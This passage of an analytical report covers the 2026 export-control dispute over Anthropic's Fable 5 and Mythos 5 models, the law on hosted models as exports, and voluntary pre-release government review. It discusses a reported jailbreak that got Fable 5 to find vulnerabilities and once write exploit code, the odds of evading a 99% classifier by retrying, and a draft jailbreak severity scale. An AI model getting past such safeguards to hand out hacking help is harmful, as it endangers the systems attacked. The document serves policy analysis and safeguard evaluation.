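|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Fable 5 was to be the first test of the June 2 executive order, and Anthropic failed to honour the order | It notified the government several times and received explicit approval |
| What warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate, and export controls were a last resort | A call with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
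| Did it refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It exposed minor flaws that weaker public models could also find |

The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

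The disagreement over whether Anthropic refused may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic chose not to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and by its own side's account it used the calls to argue that the bypass was minor. A source familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's opening position to Axios as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". But a company can decline to withdraw a product and still be willing to repair it. The repair that eventually ended the dispute took until late June to build and review, so taking the model down was the only thing Anthropic could have offered within 90 minutes that afternoon.

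Anthropic has published much more evidence than the government on how serious the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, one of them Chinese, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

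Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. Officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

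These tests show that the software flaws described in Amazon's report were easy to find, but they do not by themselves show what the same technique would have produced on harder software. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, while officials told reporters that it unlocked everything. An outsider would have to try the technique on difficult targets to know who was right.

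Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the same safeguards that other officials wanted Anthropic to fix, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter.

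The bypass also does not explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and went only to chosen partners. Concern about who those partners were explains it better. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The officials did not reveal their evidence, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Fixing Fable 5 could not have resolved either concern.

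### Pressure from outside

Customers were the first to complain about the shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among technology and security companies, some of which had only just started experimenting with the models. One customer sued the government. Politicians in France and Britain called the shutdown a reason to depend less on American AI.

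Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse its order. It had 76 signatures by the morning of June 15, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and nearly 150 by the next day, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories used other models for the same work every day. They feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders need, while Chinese developers kept those abilities.

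Some people in the security business disagreed with the letter. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes Zack Korman, the co-founder of a security start-up, who thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the export order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

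Anthropic was open to the same charge, since it had spent two months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous. But its position is consistent if the bypass was as narrow as it claims. The model can be dangerous without safeguards even if the bypass exposed little of that danger.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a June 18 letter in which four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what tests supported his finding, whether models still on the market could do the same things, and whether he had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide.

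By the available accounts, Lutnick's letter demanded licences but did not describe a fix that would end the demand. This matters for leverage because Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would, whereas companies that wanted to export 56-bit encryption in 1997 knew they had to file a plan and meet its milestones.

### How the talks went

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials over the next two days. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Government officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico was reporting a possible deal in which the two sides would develop a way to judge the severity of future jailbreaks. If both reports were right, the government had softened its position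 considerably within days, because a company that must prevent all jailbreaks has no need to rank them by severity.

Personal relations were part of the problem. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". Anthropic sent Tom Brown, a co-founder, to meet Lutnick, while Amodei stayed away. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. The concern about attitude had some basis, since an official who has to rely on a company's own reports needs to trust its managers, but a new negotiator does not alter the model.

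The effect of the outside pressure is unclear. Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation when he relaxed the order, and officials had said all along that they would lift it once Anthropic addressed their concerns. The first relaxation came on June 26, the day by which the House members had asked for answers, but daily talks were already under way and the timing may be a coincidence.

Anthropic was under more pressure than the government. Its best product was off the market while the company, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to go public. OpenAI, its closest competitor, was also preparing to go public.

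### The two letters that ended the controls

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

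Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could have signed up for Fable 5. On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He also said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models, but gave no details.

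The second letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick announced on X that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them, and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement. Reuters saw the letter itself, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three undertakings that Lutnick gave as his reasons:

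- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He did not need to reserve that right in order to send another is-informed letter, but doing so tied the threat of new restrictions to Anthropic's commitments. Those commitments now work somewhat like licence conditions, even though Anthropic no longer needs a licence.

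Fable 5 returned on July 1, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Export law apparently no longer prevented Anthropic from giving them access at once. The company may have been waiting for approval it no longer legally needed because it had just seen the risk of proceeding without it.

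### The repair to Fable 5

The main change to the product was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and intervenes when it detects a dangerous request. Fable 5 already had several classifiers. Anthropic trained the new one, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

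Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. A 99% block rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who triggers the classifier 99 times is easy to notice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days partly to investigate such patterns.

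The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 uses the Amazon technique and that the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would block about 100 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Moussouris had warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and Anthropic's description of the repair supports her warning. The company promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

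Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass would reach only harmless material. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with the widest margin of any Anthropic model, and Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report reached only material within that margin.

That description fits most of the report but perhaps not all of it. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. It treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can find it too, as they can with those in Amazon's report. But it puts writing code to exploit a vulnerability in a higher-risk class that Fable 5 is supposed to block, and Fable 5 had written such code once. Anthropic answers that much weaker models could write the same code. Officials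 could reply that Fable 5 had still done something its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

How much the repair improved safety depends on which account of the bypass is right. If weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, an attacker blocked by Fable 5 can use one of them instead, and the false alarms are mostly a loss. If the technique could have unlocked much more, the repair closed a serious gap. In both cases, the repair targets one technique, and attackers can still look for others.

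### What Anthropic promised

Fable 5 returned with the new classifier in place. Anthropic described the rest of the settlement, which concerned future conduct, under four headings.

Anthropic will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign its own engineers to help. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government quickly and share the new safeguard for independent testing. It will create teams for joint research on AI security and give the government computing power to support that research. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary, industry-wide standard for security and evaluation.

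Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, and it says the commitments include existing work as well as new proposals. The new parts lack numbers. "Expanded" access could mean a week or a month, and a "significant" allocation of computing power could be almost any amount, so an outsider would find it difficult to show that Anthropic had broken either promise. Lutnick's letter gives him the authority to decide whether it has.

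Anthropic also said it wanted Congress to turn such arrangements into regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It objected to how the government had acted, but had written on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The most concrete promise was a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* identifies the model for the proposal as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry already uses to score ordinary security flaws. If a developer and a government use the same scale, they can at least tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what to do.

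Anthropic's draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
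| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret held by a trusted researcher | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

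The first criterion therefore matters most, and it changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before its disclosure would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure the harm one model adds, but it also means that a bypass's severity rating falls whenever a competitor releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

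Anthropic said Amazon's findings showed no capability gain from the bypass that led to two models being taken offline. If so, the bypass would rate CJS-0. Officials believed it unlocked the model's full abilities, which would give it a high score on the same criterion. With the scale, both sides would have seen where they disagreed, but they could not have settled the dispute without also accepting the same tester.

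For now, developers mostly judge for themselves how severe a jailbreak is. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he complains that developers listen to jailbreak reports but contest their severity, decide for themselves when to update a safeguard, and do not guarantee to act. Developers have an interest in giving jailbreaks of their own models low severity scores, while a government that has already ordered a shutdown has an interest in high ones.

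### Since July

Anthropic said in June that it would share more details soon, and it published the draft scale shortly after Fable 5 returned. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. In late November, five months later, Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, and the company does not seem to have turned it into an agreed industry standard.

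The other promises are harder for outsiders to track because early access, warnings about misuse and joint research mostly happen in private. Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation at the July hearing. His praise is encouraging but weak evidence, because the hearing took place about two weeks after the settlement, when the company had strong reasons to cooperate.

Commerce does not appear to have reimposed the controls on either model, but Kessler made a general threat at the same hearing. Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the June 2 executive order is voluntary. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stayed outside the order's process, and that companies now knew this, according to S&P Global.

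## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Kessler's threat to restrict other developers' models depends on BIS having power over hosted models. Export law gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It is not clear that any of these happens when someone types a question into a model on an American server and reads the reply. Mayer Brown notes that before June 2026 the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export. No court has decided whether the department may do so.

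### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited one section of ECRA and one regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the military-intelligence rule. Under that rule, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or another listed country. The rule was convenient because it applies to any item under BIS's jurisdiction, including items not on the control list.

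Concern about foreign military intelligence is a poor basis for a ban on all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The ban covered companies incorporated abroad as well as individuals, and it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern, but says that requiring a licence on this ground for all countries and uses is unprecedented.

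The best argument for such a wide ban is that a customer in a friendly country can pass answers on to an unfriendly one, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its customers were. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution by showing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from the wrong people, which the two sides dispute. The argument about passing on answers would also justify restricting American citizens, who can forward an answer to Beijing as easily as Canadians can, but the letter did not apply to citizens.

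The section of ECRA that Lutnick cited, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It doesn't require a link to military intelligence, so it suits a worldwide ban much better. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as Commerce's first use of the provision against a commercially available AI model.

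The problem with this ground is procedural. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 understood ECRA to require an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. In their letter, which Liccardo's office published, they asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it. Kessler testified that Commerce's letter needed no interagency review, which answers part of their question. His view is easier to accept for the military-intelligence rule, which provides for such letters, than for controls that require Commerce to identify a technology first.

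Both grounds also depend on the models being "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary (the regulations say "required") to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The regulations' definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, so its drafters did not have systems like Fable 5 in mind.

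If Commerce classified the models as software instead, the deemed-export rule might not apply. The rule excludes object code, and a model that only a computer can read looks more like object code than source code.

### Weights, answers and access

Even if the models are controlled technology, Anthropic has exported that technology only if a foreign person receives it. That person could receive the weights, an individual answer, or access to the running model.

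The case for controlling the weights is the strongest, because Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both regard them as the technology itself. A developer could still argue that weights are a kind of object code, so showing them to a foreign colleague in California would not be a deemed export. A court might well resist that conclusion, because it would leave a developer's most valuable possession less protected than an engineering drawing. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controls on the weights cannot justify cutting those customers off.

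The published control on model weights from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would not have helped, because BIS had promised not to enforce it and it did not cover customers.

Rozenshtein's theory about answers would cover some customers. Working code for breaking into a computer system might count as information necessary for the development or use of a cyberattack tool, and the export rules already control some of those tools. Anthropic has clearly released the answer, because the user receives it.

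But very few answers would meet this definition. A draft contract or a corrected payroll program is not controlled technology, whoever reads it. The theory would support requiring Anthropic to block dangerous answers to foreigners, which its classifiers were already meant to do for everyone. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if the classifiers often failed.

The letter also fit this theory poorly. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the two models and did not mention individual answers. BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not a release, and answers a model has not yet given are only potential access. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been trying to control the models' offensive abilities rather than claim jurisdiction over AI models generally. If so, the letter was much broader than that purpose required.

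In practice, the government relied on the theory that access itself is an export. Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, shows this most clearly. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", including for deemed exports (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A foreign engineer at an American power company would have used the model without ever holding its weights, so she needed an exemption only if using it was an export.

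BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software since 2009. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were all still on its website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, in BIS's view, no export occurs when a foreign person uses software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Nearly all use of Fable 5 would meet those conditions.

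The word "release" in the regulations is another obstacle to treating use of a hosted model as an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal the underlying technology. According to Harvard Law Review, a Fable 5 user sees only a reply, not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The government could lose even if a court agreed that giving someone access to a model transfers it. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software, which roughly means software already available to the public. Fable 5 had been on sale to anyone for three days when Lutnick sent his letter. If opening an account counts as receiving the model, Anthropic could argue that it had already released the model to the public. The government would then have to argue that access transfers the model without publishing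 it. That would be difficult but not impossible, since Anthropic kept control of the model and could withdraw it. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply is that users can copy much of a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, users send a model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If the answers are enough to rebuild those abilities in China, the government can argue that supplying answers has much the same effect as exporting the model.

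Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

This argument is convincing for foreigners living in the United States, but less so for users abroad. The exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and BIS has long treated sending object code out of the country as an ordinary export, according to Wiley. For users abroad, the more important point is that distillation takes a great many questions, so an engineer who asks for help with a few dozen programs a day is not copying Fable 5. The risk of distillation could justify requiring a licence for customers who send huge numbers of questions or work for rival developers,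 but hardly for every foreigner.

Distillation was also not the government's stated concern. Lutnick cited military intelligence, and officials talked about a jailbreak that exposed hacking abilities. A user could do that kind of harm with a single successful prompt, without copying the model.

The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that letting a foreigner use the model is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

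### Two Canadians

Suppose a Canadian software engineer uses Fable 5 from an office in Toronto, then moves to Seattle on a work visa and keeps using it there. Another Canadian, also on a work visa, handles the model's weights at Anthropic in San Francisco. The table shows when Anthropic would need a licence under each theory, assuming Commerce has validly controlled the thing in question.

| What Commerce controls | Engineer in Toronto | Same engineer in Seattle | Anthropic employee with the weights |
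|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No | Probably yes |
| Dangerous answers | Only for those answers | Only for those answers | Only for those answers |
| Access to the model | Yes, for all use | Yes, for all use | Yes, for all use |

If someone uses the model from Toronto, the government would have to show an ordinary export, which the letter described as "sending or taking" the model out of the United States. The model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. Unless some of that text is controlled technology, the regulations as BIS has interpreted them since 2009 give little support for a licence requirement.

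When the engineer is in Seattle, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule and show a release. Its case is weaker here because the object-code exclusion also applies. The rule would stop applying to her if she became a permanent resident of the United States, even if she used the same model and asked the same questions.

The employee in San Francisco can inspect or copy the weights, so there is probably a release, which the law treats as an export to Canada. If he had permission to open the files but never used it, there would be no release, because BIS does not count potential access.

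Canada is not among the countries listed in the military-intelligence rule. So even for the employee, Commerce would need either a reason to fear that the weights would go from him to a listed country or a valid control under the emerging-technology provision. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would also count as Canadian under the deemed-export rule. The June letter made no such distinctions and required a licence for the engineer in either city, for the employee, and for everyone else who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident.

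### The Legion lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company much like the engineer's employer, took the question to the federal district court in Washington. It sued the government, asking the judge to set aside the June 12 letter, and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on a platform built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web.

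Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the letter exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion's strongest argument was probably that Commerce had no statutory power over access to a hosted model.

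Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts from controls to protect the exchange of ideas with people abroad. But Lutnick's letter was based on ECRA, which has no such exemption. Legion would have had to persuade the judge that IEEPA's exemption applied anyway, or rely on the export regulations' exemption for published software, which, according to the Harvard Law Review, protects the same First Amendment values.

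Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. While negotiating with Commerce, it told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It would have been the stronger plaintiff, since the letter was addressed to it and its staff needed licences, but suing might have ended the talks that eventually restored access to its models.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on its claims. It is still an open question "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", which is how Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, described the issue in a comment reproduced in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

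### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had started work on a new power over remote access before the June letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access under ECRA and punish violations. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy.

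The House bill defines remote access broadly. According to a Congressional Research Service summary on the website Congress Docket, the definition covers access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under American jurisdiction from anywhere other than the item's physical location. Commerce could add other forms of access by regulation. The power to control remote access would apply only where "the use of the item could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

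This would probably settle the main question in the government's favour. Whether the engineer is in Toronto or Seattle, she is a foreign person using the internet to reach a model on an American server, unless she is in the data centre itself. BIS would no longer have to classify her use of the model as an export or a release. It would still have to show a serious risk, and a ban on every foreigner would be hard to defend on the basis of military intelligence in a few countries.

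The Senate version, which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says it defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A summary by the bill-tracking site PRIA, *Remote Access Security Act*, describes it as covering "Infrastructure as a Service", which means renting raw computing power, and only for items on the control list. Someone using Fable 5 gets a finished service rather than raw computing power, and Fable 5 is not on the list. If Congress passed the Senate's text, the government's power over hosted models might remain as uncertain as it is now.

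Opponents of the June letter treat the House vote as evidence that BIS does not already have the power. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American online software. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, states only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access.

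BIS's conduct in November 2026 is better evidence that remote use is not already an export. It restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies by requiring licences to ship the chips to data centres that serve those companies. If remote use were already an export, BIS could have controlled the rental directly. However, it may have chosen to control shipments because they are easier to track than rental customers. Still, Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

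BIS could try to change that position without Congress by rewriting its definition of "release" to include the use of a hosted model. Under ECRA, it could do so without the usual notice and comment. Harvard Law Review observes that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's authority to count deemed exports as exports, which might help the bureau defend a wider definition. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take the more modest step of deciding which technical abilities cause concern and publishing a control in a holding category, 0Y521, so that developers would know which models were at risk. The control would still apply only to exports, so it would not by itself cover the engineer in Toronto.

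The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where Latham & Watkins described it as awaiting action. On June 25, while Fable 5 was offline, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and urged Congress to pass it. The Senate does not appear to have acted on it since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

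## Voluntary review before release: the June 2026 order, GPT-5.6 and the September accord

BIS's power over hosted models is uncertain, and Congress has not yet expanded it. The administration has therefore relied mostly on developers' consent to examine models before release. President Trump set out a plan for these reviews in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. By the end of June, OpenAI had withheld a model from most of its customers at officials' request.

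### How the order works

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers. Section 3, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

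The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls giving this job to an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian body such as NIST, a significant choice. The NSA is probably better than any civilian agency at judging how useful a model would be to a hacker. But it also exploits software flaws to spy, so it has an interest in seeing these models early that has little to do with public safety.

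Ropes & Gray also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold. The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask the government about a model still in development, but the developer presumably has to show officials the model to get a useful answer. A foreign developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

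Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these organisations, which get the model before the public does, partly so that they can repair their own systems. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as ending with the public launch. If a developer planned to supply its partners on September 1, the government could have the model from August 2. The order sets no length for the partners' head start, so the public might wait until October or later.

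Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves any power they have under other laws. This meant the Commerce Department could demand licences from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into the voluntary process could not sue under the order.

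### From 90 days to 30

Trump had postponed a similar order in May (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and the signed text is nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, through the director of NIST, which houses the testing centre CAISI.

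Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Their concern was reasonable, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 only 63 days after announcing its first Mythos model, and a 90-day review could last longer than a model remains its developer's best. A defender of the longer period could reply that frequent releases call for more testing, because each new model has abilities that nobody outside the company has examined.

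Politico called the cut a victory for the industry, and it matches what companies asked for, though some wanted more. Lobbying may not explain the whole delay. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials also disagreed about how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, and that the infighting held up the order for weeks.

Both 30 and 90 days are upper limits in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could offer the government a week or no time at all. The limit matters mainly as a shared guide to how much time officials can request without seeming unreasonable.

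### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI tried voluntary review before the framework existed. It showed officials GPT-5.6, a family of three models, for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the models at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios.

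Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

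OpenAI's tests give that concern some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety policy. It gave the fact that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model as one reason for a phased release.

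On Friday, June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or keep the number so low. The government's request may therefore have affected the size of the first phase more than the decision to stagger the release.

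CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*), and OpenAI released all three models to the public on July 9. Most customers had waited 13 days, one day less than the 14-day limit on government review that some in the industry had wanted, though officials had had access to the model for much longer.

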